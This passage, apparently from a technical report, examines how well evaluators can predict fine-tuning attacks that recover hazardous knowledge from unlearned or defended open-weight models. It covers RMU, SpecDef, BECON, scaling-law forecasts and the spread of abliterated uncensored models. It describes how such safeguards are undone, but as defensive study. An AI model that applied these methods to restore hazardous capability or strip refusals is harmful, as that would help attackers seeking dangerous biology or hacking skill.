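In an ordinary model, suppression and resistance are close to zero. Suppose an evaluator studies many such models and finds that a certain fine-tuning procedure adds about five points to their scores. The evaluator would then forecast 75% for a model that scores 70%. If unlearning then lowers that model's score to 25%, the evaluator would use the same rule to forecast 30%. But the knowledge is still stored, so an attack that undoes the suppression will bring the score back to about 70%.

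The same error can reverse a ranking. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, O'Brien's strictly filtered model started well ahead of the RMU model but took more than five times as many steps to reach 60%. Loss can be similarly misleading. Glarou and Jaggi's two suppressed models had very different losses but almost equal recovery budgets.

A model trained to resist fine-tuning could give the same answers as a model without that training, and have similar internal activity, but respond very differently to further training. Tests of present behaviour would not reveal this difference. It makes more sense to look for it in the curvature of the loss, which describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights.

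Developers can also make a test less informative by using it to design their defences. If a developer adjusts an unlearning method until prompts and probes no longer detect the knowledge, a clean result on those tests does not show whether the method removed the knowledge or only hid it from them. Prompts and probes that the developer never used would be better evidence, although RMU's results suggest that even these can miss knowledge that fine-tuning restores.

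None of the three prediction studies tested a defended model or a hazardous task. Zeng and colleagues used general question answering, Kang and colleagues used mathematics, and Patel and colleagues mainly measured present ability. A better test would use models that score about the same on hazardous questions for different reasons, such as filtering, unlearning or resistance training. Researchers would measure each signal, run the same attacks on every model, and check whether the signal predicts the recovery budget. Because the starting scores would be roughly equal, a signal could predict the budget well only by detecting differences that those scores miss. Che and colleagues have published 64 of their models, and O'Brien's filtered models are also public, so other groups could start this test now, although the two sets have different base models.

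For unlearned models, predicting the outcome of a fine-tuning attack may save little computation over running it. In Che and colleagues' experiments, one step of fine-tuning on 64 passages of harmless biology raised the WMDP score by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. They describe all their fine-tuning attacks as taking at most 16 steps, though their list of settings includes some of 50. Their automated prompt searches ran the model between 630 and 25,600 times. These counts aren't exactly comparable, because a training step processes many examples and also adjusts the weights. But searching for a revealing prompt probably took more computation than fine-tuning.

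## Can the curvature of the loss predict how fast a model will learn a harmful task?

Curvature can indicate that ordinary fine-tuning settings will ruin a model, but there is little evidence that it predicts how many steps a harmful task takes to learn. Formulas from optimisation theory give only an upper bound on the number of steps needed. In one experiment, a model altered to have much greater curvature learned faster than the original.

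### Walking downhill

Picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which every possible setting of the weights is a place. Fine-tuning starts from the released weights and moves downhill, towards a place where the loss on the new task is low. The gradient is the slope at the current place, and each step changes the weights by

change = −(learning rate × gradient).

Curvature is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. With a single weight w and a loss of ½cw², the slope is cw and the curvature is c, so one step gives

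new w = (1 − learning rate × c) × w.

With a learning rate of 1/c, the weight reaches the bottom in one step. Between 1/c and 2/c, it overshoots but still ends up closer to the bottom than it was. Above 2/c, every step moves it further away and the loss keeps growing, which is called divergence.

High curvature in one direction can slow progress in every other direction, because they all share a learning rate. Suppose the loss forms a valley with a curvature of 100 across it and 1 along it. The learning rate has to stay below 0.02. At 0.01, one step reaches the valley floor, but each step covers only 1% of the remaining distance along it, so going 99% of the way takes about 460 steps. If the curvature across the valley were 1,000, the learning rate would have to be ten times smaller, and the same progress would take about 4,600 steps.

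The Hessian is a table that records how the slope of the loss along each weight changes when any weight changes. For a model with 8 billion weights, it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Its largest singular value is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, ignoring the sign. An evaluator can estimate this value without writing out the table by picking a random direction, computing how the gradient changes along it, using the result as the next direction, and repeating until the process settles on the most curved one. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, uses 50 repetitions. Each repetition takes at least as much computation as a training step on the same data, so measuring the curvature could take more computation than the 23 or so steps that undid RMU.

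### Two bounds on the number of steps

Rosati and colleagues build their theory on two standard results, which use these symbols:

- k is the number of training steps.
- L is the smoothness constant, a ceiling on the curvature anywhere in the landscape. It is at least as large as the largest singular value of the Hessian.
- d is the distance between the starting weights and the weights that training is heading for.
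- ε is the tolerance, or how close to finished the training has to get.

Ordinary gradient descent, with a learning rate of 1/L, is certain to reach its target if

k ≥ (L × d ÷ ε)²,

where ε is a slope gentle enough to count as flat. Nesterov's accelerated method, which carries over momentum from earlier steps, is certain to reach its target if

k ≥ √(2 × L × d² ÷ ε) − 1,

where ε is how far the loss may remain above its minimum. The second result also requires the loss to be convex, or bowl-shaped.

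For example, suppose L and d are both 1, with a tolerance of 0.1 in the first formula and 0.001 in the second. The bounds are 100 steps for gradient descent and 44 for the accelerated method. If only the smoothness constant L changes, rising to 10, the first bound grows by a factor of 100, to 10,000 steps, and the second by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten), to 141.

The factor of 100 depends on holding the distance fixed. Rosati and colleagues derive the first bound from a tighter one:

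k ≥ 2 × L × (starting loss − final loss) ÷ ε².

They then replace the difference in loss with its largest possible value, ½ × L × d², which introduces a second factor of L. If the difference in loss stays fixed instead, making the smoothness constant ten times larger makes the bound only ten times larger. This is the fairer comparison for a developer who raises a model's curvature without changing its answers, since the starting loss stays the same.

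### Enough steps and necessary steps

Both bounds give a number of steps that is enough, but training may need far fewer, so a larger bound doesn't prove that training will be slower. In the example with a single weight, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/c reaches the bottom in one step whether the curvature c is 1 or a million. With the distance fixed, the gradient-descent bound would be a trillion times larger when the curvature is a million.

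The curvature can also change from its value at the released weights as training proceeds. In *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) found in experiments on a range of classification tasks that well-chosen settings let a model avoid sharply curved regions early in training, or move out of them into flatter ones that tolerate a higher learning rate. The common practice of starting with a low learning rate and raising it gradually can help.

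The valley was slow because it was steep in one direction and gentle in another. The condition number captures this contrast:

κ = largest singular value of the Hessian ÷ smallest singular value.

For a bowl-shaped loss that curves upwards in every direction, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/L satisfies

(distance after t steps)² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × (starting distance)².

The valley has a condition number of 100, so this bound guarantees that training will cover 99% of the distance to the minimum within about 920 steps. Training actually takes 460 steps to get that far. The bound is much closer to the true figure than the previous one, but it still gives only an upper limit on the distance left.

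*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* makes the same objection and argues that the size of the gradient also matters. Its method, BECON, raises an estimate of the condition number for harmful text and reduces the gradient around the released weights. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. Without the defence, 23.9% of the model's answers to malicious prompts were harmful. This fell to 20.1% when they only raised the condition number, 10.4% when they only reduced the gradient, and 3.7% when they did both. Curvature contributed less than the gradient, but BECON uses only a rough estimate of the condition number, and a better estimate might have helped more.

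A model whose loss is flat at the start of fine-tuning can still learn a harmful task under a longer attack. When the researchers trained the protected model on harmful examples alone, 1% of its answers were harmful after five passes through the data and 52.5% after a hundred. Raising the learning rate fifty-fold had a similar effect, with 54.8% of answers harmful. The slope and curvature measured at the released weights would have been the same before each attack.

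### Making one task hard and another easy

A developer would like harmful tasks to be hard to learn and harmless ones to stay easy. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, define an immunised model in these terms. Its condition number must be much higher for the harmful task than it would be without the model's learned features, and no higher for the original task. The model must also remain good at the original task. They combine the first two requirements in the relative immunisation ratio:

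RIR = (factor by which κ changes on the harmful task) ÷ (factor by which κ changes on the original task).

In the paper's first experiment, the original task was to predict the size of a house's plot and the "harmful" one was to predict its price. The paper's method multiplied the condition number by about 19 for prices and by 0.05 for plot sizes, and the ratio between the two was 356. Raising the condition number for prices as far as possible multiplied it by 90, but it also multiplied the condition number for plot sizes by 72, so the model became harder to train on both tasks.

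They also tested 90 pairs of tasks on handwritten digits, and the average ratio was 70. They then tested two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using two "harmful" tasks: recognising car models and guessing the country where a photograph was taken. Ratios for the classifiers ranged from 3.5 to 41. In the car experiment, the method lowered the ImageNet accuracy of the older classifier, ResNet18, from 68.2% to 62.4%, while the other classifier became slightly more accurate.

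In these experiments, the attacker trains only a linear probe on top of the frozen model. Someone who holds the weights can also train the layers underneath, which changes the condition number that was supposed to slow them down. In the house-price experiment, an attacker wouldn't need gradient descent, because a linear regression with 79 inputs has an exact solution that any statistics package can compute. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only linear models, and they did not test language models.

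Their analysis points to a problem that probably applies more widely. If the harmful and harmless data vary most in the same directions, no set of features can make one task hard to learn and leave the other easy. House prices and plot sizes may be different enough to separate, but vaccine research and biological weapons research draw on much of the same biology.

### Reading curvature from the weights

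Rosati and colleagues connect curvature to something an evaluator can compute directly from a model's files. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any input. Parts of the Hessian are a product of three matrices, A × B × C, where B is the weight matrix of one layer and the other two depend on the data and the neighbouring layers. In that case,

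σ₁(Hessian) ≥ σ(A) × σ₁(B) × σ(C) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂.

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value, and σ(A) and σ(C) are whichever singular values of A and C give the tightest bound. The two cosines, which lie between 0 and 1, measure how well the directions that the matrices stretch line up. If a layer stretches its input a thousand times more, the curvature must rise roughly in proportion, unless the alignment is very poor.

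They checked this on tiny networks whose Hessians they could calculate exactly. The table gives averages over 30 random three-layer networks.

| Largest singular value of the layer | Lower bound on curvature | Actual curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 37 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 309 | 580 |
| 5,000 | 1,470 | 3,518 |

This lower bound can confirm sharp curvature but can't rule it out, because the curvature may come from somewhere else. The table also shows the curvature of the network's output, which is only part of the curvature of the loss. That part matters most when the model does badly on the new examples, and another term can dominate once the model fits them well. The weights are therefore more informative about the start of an attack than about its end.

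In a second experiment, small networks with larger singular values took more steps to train. But Rosati and colleagues set the learning rate to 0.1 divided by the measured curvature, so a network with ten times the curvature trained at a tenth of the learning rate. The experiment can't show whether a higher rate would have worked.

### Same answers, different training

SpecDef, the defence that Rosati and colleagues developed from this theory, raises the curvature of a model's loss without changing what the model does. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a single weight, 2. A developer can replace that weight with two in a row, 2,000 and 0.001, and the output stays the same. Adding 0.001 to the second weight then doubles the output, whereas adding 0.001 to the original weight would change it by 0.05%. For a squared-error loss, the curvature in the direction of the second weight is four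 million times the original curvature. SpecDef enlarges the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers and adds a layer after each to cancel the increase.

Even with a multiplier of a billion, the altered model's scores on four general benchmarks changed by at most one point, and its perplexity hardly changed. The multiplier had a much larger effect on fine-tuning. Without SpecDef, the Llama model treated with ELM reached 60% on the WMDP biology questions in 26 to 120 steps. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run at all five learning rates diverged under the doubled-perplexity rule, after 10 to 13 steps on average, and accuracy ended at around 20%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also diverged in every run with this multiplier, even though the attack trained only low-rank adapters.

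The model broke rather than learning slowly. The bounds assume that the attacker lowers the learning rate to suit the curvature and then trains for a very long time, but these attacks used ordinary learning rates, down to one in a million. Rosati and colleagues stopped there because unaltered models failed to learn within 510 steps at lower rates, and they argue that updates eventually become too small to have any numerical effect. But a rate that is too low to be useful for a weight of 2 may work for a weight of 0.001, so the lowest useful rate could be lower for an altered model.

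Smaller multipliers sometimes made learning faster. With the Muon optimiser at the highest of three learning rates, the unaltered model took an average of 316 steps to reach 60%. With a multiplier of 1,000 it took 140, and no run diverged. An evaluator who ranked the two models by curvature would have predicted the opposite order. There were only three runs and they varied a lot, but Rosati and colleagues expect the speed-up, because raising the curvature also enlarges the gradients, so each step makes more progress as long as it stays small enough to avoid divergence.

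SpecDef therefore provides a real pair of models that can't be distinguished by behavioural tests, even though one learns the hazardous material in a few dozen steps and the other stops working under the same attack. You could quickly tell them apart from their weights, because the altered model has extra layers and very large singular values.

### What a curvature score would be worth

Rosati and colleagues prove that an informed attacker can undo this whole class of resistance with computation that grows only linearly with model size. In a test on a model with 360 million weights, SpecDef at a multiplier of ten million produced high curvature, but undoing the defense less than tripled the time per training step, from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

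A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe to publish. It depends as much on how the developer has written down the model's weights as on what the model knows, and a developer could raise it almost at will without removing any hazardous knowledge. The score may still be useful for predicting accidents. If someone fine-tunes a high-scoring model with standard settings for a harmless purpose, and would otherwise weaken its refusals without noticing, the training will probably fail. SpecDef would also hinder the training they intended, since it obstructs training on every subject.

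A low score isn't good evidence of danger either, because it doesn't show whether the model has any hazardous knowledge to recover. RMU's model and O'Brien's filtered models could have similar curvature and still differ greatly in how much they have to learn. Rosati and colleagues' analysis also suggests that some earlier defences might resist training by reducing curvature in particular directions rather than raising it. A score based on the largest singular value could then miss the effect or count it as a weakness.

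Curvature may be most useful to an evaluator for checking a failed attack. If the attack diverged and the curvature is extreme, the failure is weak evidence about what the model could learn.

A more informative measurement would use the curvature in the direction that fine-tuning moves the weights, since the most sharply curved direction may have little to do with the harmful task. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses this curvature to study how much a model forgets. For small changes, the damage to its original abilities depends on how far the weights move and how sharply the pretraining loss curves in that direction. This could help predict whether an attacked model will still meet a utility constraint. To predict how quickly the model learns the harmful task, an evaluator would need to make the same measurement on the harmful loss, and would have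 to begin fine-tuning to find the direction.

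## Can a small fine-tuning run stand in for a full one?

Even if an evaluator has to fine-tune a model to learn anything reliable, a full run isn't always necessary. If a small run reaches the recovery threshold, the evaluator has shown the danger and can stop. A small run that falls short is poor evidence that a full run would too, but small runs can show which models or settings deserve a full one.

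A small run may use less data or fewer steps, a smaller model, or a harmless subject in place of the hazardous one. Each of these differences needs its own extrapolation to the full run, and a method that works for one may fail for another.

### From a short run to a long one

As the amount of fine-tuning data grows, a model's loss on new examples usually falls quickly and then levels off. The usual formula is a power law,

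L(D) = B ÷ D^β + E,

where D is the number of training examples and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. The evaluator chooses B and β to match the results. While the loss is still far above E, the formula gives nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes, which is easy to extend.

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, found that this line fails for small datasets. They fine-tuned 30 models of 100 million to 7 billion weights on translation, summarisation and a mixture of instructions, with between 200 and 1.6 million examples. At first the loss fell more slowly than the power law allows, and only later did it settle onto the line. They call the slow stretch the pre-power phase, and their rectified law accounts for it by adding a term for what the model already knows:

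L(D) = B ÷ (D_l + D^β) + E.

D_l, the pre-learned data size, expresses the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data, like Hernandez and colleagues' effective data transferred. Suppose D_l is 100 and β is 0.5. Increasing the fine-tuning data from 100 examples to 400 raises the denominator from 110 to 120, so the removable part of the loss falls by only 8%. Increasing it from 1 million to 4 million raises the denominator from 1,100 to 2,100, and the removable loss falls by 48%. Someone who had seen only the results for 100 and 400 examples might conclude that more data hardly helps.

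The rectified law fitted the results better than the power law, with an average error of 0.007 compared with 0.036. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) tested the rectified law on Llama 3.2 3B's error rate on mathematics problems. The law predicted the results for larger datasets well, but the version that left out pre-learned data did not.

To forecast a model's final loss, Lin and colleagues train it on part of the data, then on half of that part, then on a quarter, and so on. They fit a straight line to the results, stop when the result from a smaller dataset no longer falls on it, and extend the line to the full dataset. The table shows how well these forecasts correlated with the models' true results. The figures in brackets come from comparing the models' losses after training on the partial dataset, without extending a line.

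| Share of data used | Instructions | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.91 (0.61) | 0.99 (0.94) | 0.99 (0.93) |
| 1/64 | 0.61 (0.29) | 0.86 (0.65) | 0.92 (0.81) |
| 1/512 | 0.46 (0.16) | 0.62 (0.35) | 0.91 (0.65) |

Extrapolating helps because the ranking of models can change as the dataset grows. In one comparison of four models, the one that ended up best had done badly on small datasets. Extrapolation works less well when every result comes from the pre-power phase, but Lin and colleagues note that the evaluator can often detect this because the line fits badly.

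None of these models had a defence against fine-tuning. A model treated with RMU might deviate from the scaling law in the opposite direction, because a few steps can undo the suppression and make the loss drop steeply before ordinary learning takes over. Many attacks also make several passes through a small dataset. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), a paper on document search models, points out that scaling laws that assume one pass can't predict the lowest loss reached with repeated passes.

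Reinforcement learning needs a different curve, because its results are usually success rates, which can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use an S-shaped one:

score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^s).

Here C is the compute spent so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics for 100,000 processor-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely matched the rest. They left out roughly the first 1,500 hours because including them made the fits less stable. They also found that training methods that lead at small compute budgets can fall behind at large ones.

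Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared this S-shape with a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of training Qwen3 14B, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps the two curves were often almost identical, so the early fit gave an evaluator little basis for choosing between them. After step 200, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the version trained on mathematics and code levelled off.

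These studies extrapolated only two or three times beyond their data. Patel and colleagues give an example from pretraining that extrapolates further. A sigmoid, another S-shaped curve, fit a model's accuracy well over the first 80,000 steps. At 1.4 million steps, after about 18 times as much compute, it overestimated accuracy by roughly 11 percentage points.

### A plateau that ends

Overshooting makes a model look more dangerous than it is. For a developer about to publish weights, the worse error is to mistake a pause for a ceiling. In the following invented example, an evaluator plans an attack of 100 million tokens but stops after 10 million. The results so far fit

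score = 41 − 16 × 2^(−t ÷ 2),

where t is millions of tokens. The gap to 41% halves every 2 million tokens, so the forecast for the full run is 41%.

| Tokens (millions) | Forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 37% | 37% |
| 6 | 39% | 39% |
| 8 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| 20 | 41% | 42% |
| 40 | 41% | 46% |
| 60 | 41% | 58% |
| 80 | 41% | 70% |
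| 100 | 41% | 76% |

With a recovery threshold of 60%, the forecast is that the attack will never succeed, but in the full run it succeeds after about 63 million tokens.

A forecast that extends ten times beyond its data needs testing over a similar distance, at least on a comparable model. The evaluator might instead test it on nearby held-out checkpoints, fitting the curve to the first 4 million tokens and predicting the scores at 6, 8 and 10 million. Those predictions would be perfect, but all three checkpoints come before the scores rise, so the test wouldn't show whether the forecast can predict the rise.

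An interval calculated from this one curve wouldn't give much warning either. It would be narrow, since the points fit so well, and it would cover random noise but not the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape. Trying a second shape is more informative. A straight line through the scores at 4 and 8 million tokens, on a logarithmic axis, gives about 51% at 100 million. That is also far too low, but reporting "41% to 51%, depending on the curve" would at least show that the data don't settle the matter. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most leave out details needed to reproduce the fit.

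Doubling the budget to 20 million tokens gives a score of 42%, one point above the forecast. The sampling error on a test of 1,000 questions is about 1.6 points, so the forecast looks accurate. Doubling the budget again gives 46%, five points above the forecast, which is the first clear sign that the forecast is wrong. By then the evaluator has used 40% of the full budget.

A learning-rate sweep could reveal a late rise sooner, because a higher rate can make it happen earlier. RMU, for example, looked resistant only at the lowest rate Rosati and colleagues tried. If the invented model reached 50% within 10 million tokens at a higher rate, the evaluator would know that the plateau at 41% came from the settings.

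A model's success rate can stay near zero for hundreds of training steps and then rise sharply. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 4B to write programs for puzzles in an invented language. Before training, the model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each, so ordinary reinforcement learning had no successes to reward and failed. The researchers instead gave the model partial credit for each test its program passed, for about 100 steps, and then rewarded only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for roughly 450 more steps, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%. An evaluator who stopped at step 500 would have reported that the model could not learn the task.

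*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives the same pattern for tasks of increasing length. In its theory, a model masters short tasks first, gets almost no reward on the next length for a long time, and then improves quickly. If that holds for hacking, short runs are most likely to be misleading about skill at long-horizon tasks.

Signals from inside the model might show that a capability is about to rise. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny language models until each abruptly learned to continue repeated sequences. A change in one part of the network came about 975 steps before the new ability, while the best signal based on training loss came only 50 steps before. But in an artificial language designed to trigger false alarms, the internal signal also appeared in all ten models that could never learn the skill,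 so Howe had to combine it with a second signal. The paper is a single-author preprint about one well-understood ability, and nobody has identified a comparable precursor for a hazardous skill.

### From a small model to a larger one

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) used fine-tuning to forecast what stronger models could do. On some tasks, models score at chance until their pretraining loss falls to a certain point, and then accuracy climbs. Fine-tuning on the task lets weaker models beat chance, and more examples let even weaker models do so. Snell and colleagues measured how far that point shifted with different amounts of data, then extrapolated to almost no data to predict when a model would beat chance from a few solved examples in its prompt.

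They fitted two formulas together:

accuracy = floor + slope × max(E(D) − L, 0)

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + c

L is a model's pretraining loss, and E(D) is the value of L below which models fine-tuned on D examples start to beat chance. Setting D to the number of examples in the prompt gives the forecast. The team fitted the formulas to checkpoints of OpenLLaMA 3B, which scored close to chance without fine-tuning, and checked the forecasts against the 7B and 13B versions.

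Forecasts that used all the 3B checkpoints were within 0.1 nats of the true turning point on all four benchmarks. The team then removed the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could have succeeded. The table compares the pretraining compute of the first model to beat chance with that of the strongest model they needed for the forecast.

| Benchmark | Subject | Reach in pretraining compute |
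|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General exam | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Grammatical sentences | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense questions | 1.9 times |

Forecasts from weaker checkpoints were off by more than 0.1 nats. On MMLU, forecasts failed when no model in the fit had been trained with at least about 10²² operations. On GSM8K, one failure fell between two successes, which Snell and colleagues attributed to noise.

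The 0.1-nat margin is generous. In another experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama 2 models on APPS, a set of hard programming problems that even the 70B version almost never solved. They predicted that models would begin to succeed at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The predicted turning point was a loss only 0.15 nats below the 70B model's, so an error of 0.1 nats could correspond to more than a twofold difference in model size. Meta never released a larger Llama 2 to test the forecast on.

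Snell and colleagues used their formulas to forecast what models can do without fine-tuning, but an evaluator could also use them to estimate a recovery budget. For a model with pretraining loss L, the smallest dataset that would lift it above chance is the D for which E(D) = L. The shift was about the same for 3B, 7B and 13B models with equal loss, so evaluators may be able to learn about a large model from a small one. But the team did not test whether the formulas can estimate a recovery budget, and beating chance is a low threshold. They also warn that fine-tuning may work less well on tasks that combine many skills, as agent tasks do.

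Later research found a limit to this use of pretraining loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss tracks ability across model sizes and designs as long as the pretraining data stay the same. Filtering changes the data, so a developer can't fit the formulas to ordinary small models and apply the result to a large model trained on filtered data. The small models would need to be trained on the same filtered data.

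The choice of measurement matters too. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports fine-tuning five sizes of Qwen2.5 with low-rank adapters to teach them new knowledge. In its fitted curves, a model ten times larger has 44% lower loss on text like the training data, but only 24% lower loss on multiple-choice questions of a different kind. An evaluator who relied on the first figure would overestimate how much better the larger model can use what it has learned.

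*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) shows how to report such an estimate, although it measures the compute needed for a defence rather than an attack. The defence trains models to resist adversarial text until an attack's success rate falls to 10%. A fit without the largest model gave a 95% prediction interval that contained the compute that model actually needed. Leaving out each size in turn gave slopes between 0.55 and 0.66, so a hundredfold increase in scale would multiply the compute needed by between 13 and 21. Similar checks would make it easier to judge *DETER*'s finding that protection rises with model size.

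### From a harmless subject to a hazardous one

The accuracy of forecasts varies widely even among harmless subjects, so results from medicine or mathematics, where evaluators would prefer to practise, may not carry over to weapons-related biology. With 1/512 of the data, Lin and colleagues' method had a correlation of 0.91 on summaries and 0.46 on instructions. Cheng and colleagues' curves were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. When they trained Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse.

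Many tasks don't follow a predictable curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably with pretraining. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) warns that a regular trend in one experimental set-up may not hold in another.

Defences make the comparison harder still, because developers usually suppress or filter only the hazardous subject. Fine-tuning the same model on an undefended subject is therefore a poor guide to how long the protection will last. A developer could instead apply the same defence to several harmless subjects in test models and measure how much fine-tuning it takes to recover each one. If the results were 20, 35 and 90 million tokens, a forecast for the hazardous subject should have a range at least that wide. The developer could then do a short run on a hazardous proxy task and check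 whether the early scores resemble those for any of the harmless subjects.

### What a partial run saves

Compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so a run on a tenth of the tokens uses a tenth of the compute. Lin and colleagues' method needs several runs, each half the size of the last, but together they use less than twice the compute of the largest. If the largest run uses an eighth of the data, the whole series needs at most a quarter of the compute of a full run, and if it uses 1/512, the series needs at most 0.4%.

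For many models, a full run is so cheap that the savings from a shorter one hardly matter. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on the 100 million tokens in the invented example takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 13 hours on the processor assumed earlier, and costs $40. Stopping after 10 million tokens would save $36 but lead to the wrong conclusion in that example.

The saving matters more when the evaluator searches over settings. Testing twenty combinations with three random orderings each would cost $2,400 in full runs. Doing all sixty as short runs, then running the five most promising in full, would cost $440. Running five in full instead of one gives some protection against the reversals that Khatri and colleagues found. Large reinforcement-learning runs are expensive enough to justify a forecast. At $3 per processor-hour, which is probably too low for the processors they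 used, their run of 100,000 processor-hours would cost $300,000.

A forecast is good enough for deciding which settings to try next, which of several models to test first, or whether to do a longer run. These decisions can still be right when the fitted curve has quite large errors. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) used a power law to decide what share of its labelled data to use for fine-tuning. Refitting the law to resampled data changed its parameters substantially but hardly changed the recommended share.

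Publishing the weights requires stronger evidence because the developer can't undo it. In the invented example, both curves stayed below the 60% threshold, so the decision to release would have looked stable even though it was wrong. The developer should run the most promising attacks to the end of the planned budget, and continue past it if the score is still rising.

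## Do these measurements predict what happens after release?

If tests show that anyone can easily remove a popular model's refusals, people will almost certainly do so and publish the result. It is much less clear that a low recovery budget for hazardous knowledge or skill leads to harm, because that depends on several other conditions. Someone must want the capability enough to fine-tune the model, and the score on the proxy task must reflect help that a person can use. That help must also be what the person was missing and could not have got more easily another way.

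### Who modifies released models

Several groups have counted modified models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and distinguishes original modified models from compressed copies, which run on ordinary computers. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched for keywords that suggest missing safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from about 1,200 known cases and used a neural network to find related models. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, 2026) gives a figure for abliteration, which edits a model's weights directly so that it can no longer refuse.

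| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Original models with safeguards deliberately removed | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Sokhansanj | Models matching the keywords | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Models without proper safeguards | 11,598 |
| WXXI News | Abliterated models | over 6,000 |

All of these counts are rough. Sokhansanj's keywords include "roleplay", which could describe a model with its safeguards intact. 10a Labs had a language model sort the search results and did not check its decisions by hand. Lin and colleagues checked a random sample of 84 models and found that all lacked safeguards, but their definition includes models that never had any. Their most popular example, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral 7B, a base model released without moderation, so those downloads don't measure how many people want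 a model with its refusals removed.

Download counts are a poor measure of use. Sokhansanj points out that Hugging Face doesn't publish the number of distinct users. Someone who rents a new machine every day may download the same model each time, while a company can download it once and serve thousands of customers.

The growth in modified models is clearer than their total number. WXXI News reports about 600 abliterated models for 2024, a tenth of the current number. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original modified models a month until a free tool automated the process in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. One account used the tool on 72 families of models in 79 days. 10a Labs recorded publication dates but did not calculate how soon after a model's release the first modified version appears. Since the process can take only a few minutes, the delay probably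 depends mostly on how soon someone decides to do it.

Sokhansanj tested a selection of models on unsafe requests, and the modified ones complied with 74.1% on average, compared with 18.8% for the originals. WXXI News cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre, which found that abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumber those made by other methods. Abliteration involves no training, so a recovery budget measured in fine-tuning steps doesn't apply to it. An evaluator who reports that a model's refusals survive 500 steps may therefore have tested a method that most people wouldn't use.

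All this evidence is about removing refusals, and there is much less about people adding hazardous capability. 10a Labs found 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators on GitHub that used models without safeguards. It describes them as conventional applications built on models already in circulation. Their developers adapted them for hacking through prompts, tools and interfaces, without changing the models further. Lin and colleagues describe fine-tuning on toxic data to make a model better at producing malicious content, but a model trained this way may just be more willing to answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) mentions numerous models fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards, without separating the two.

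### One public copy is enough

A recovery budget measures the resources the first person needs to recover a capability. If that person publishes the modified model, everyone else can just download it. 10a Labs found that other people repackaged each original modified model an average of 2.4 times, and that three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its 936 models still circulate.

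Some users don't need to download a modified model to use it. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers modified versions of open models, including GLM-5.3, through a web browser. The company says the service is for security testing, but it has not yet introduced robust identity checks.

This changes what a higher recovery budget can achieve. Suppose N people are able to fine-tune a model, and each has a probability p of doing so and publishing the result. If they decide independently,

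chance of at least one public variant = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a thousand people each have a 1% chance of releasing a modified model, at least one release is practically certain. If a safeguard makes the attack hard enough to cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one release is still 63%. It falls to about 10% only when each person's chance is 0.01%. A modified model will therefore probably become public even if a safeguard discourages nine out of ten potential attackers.

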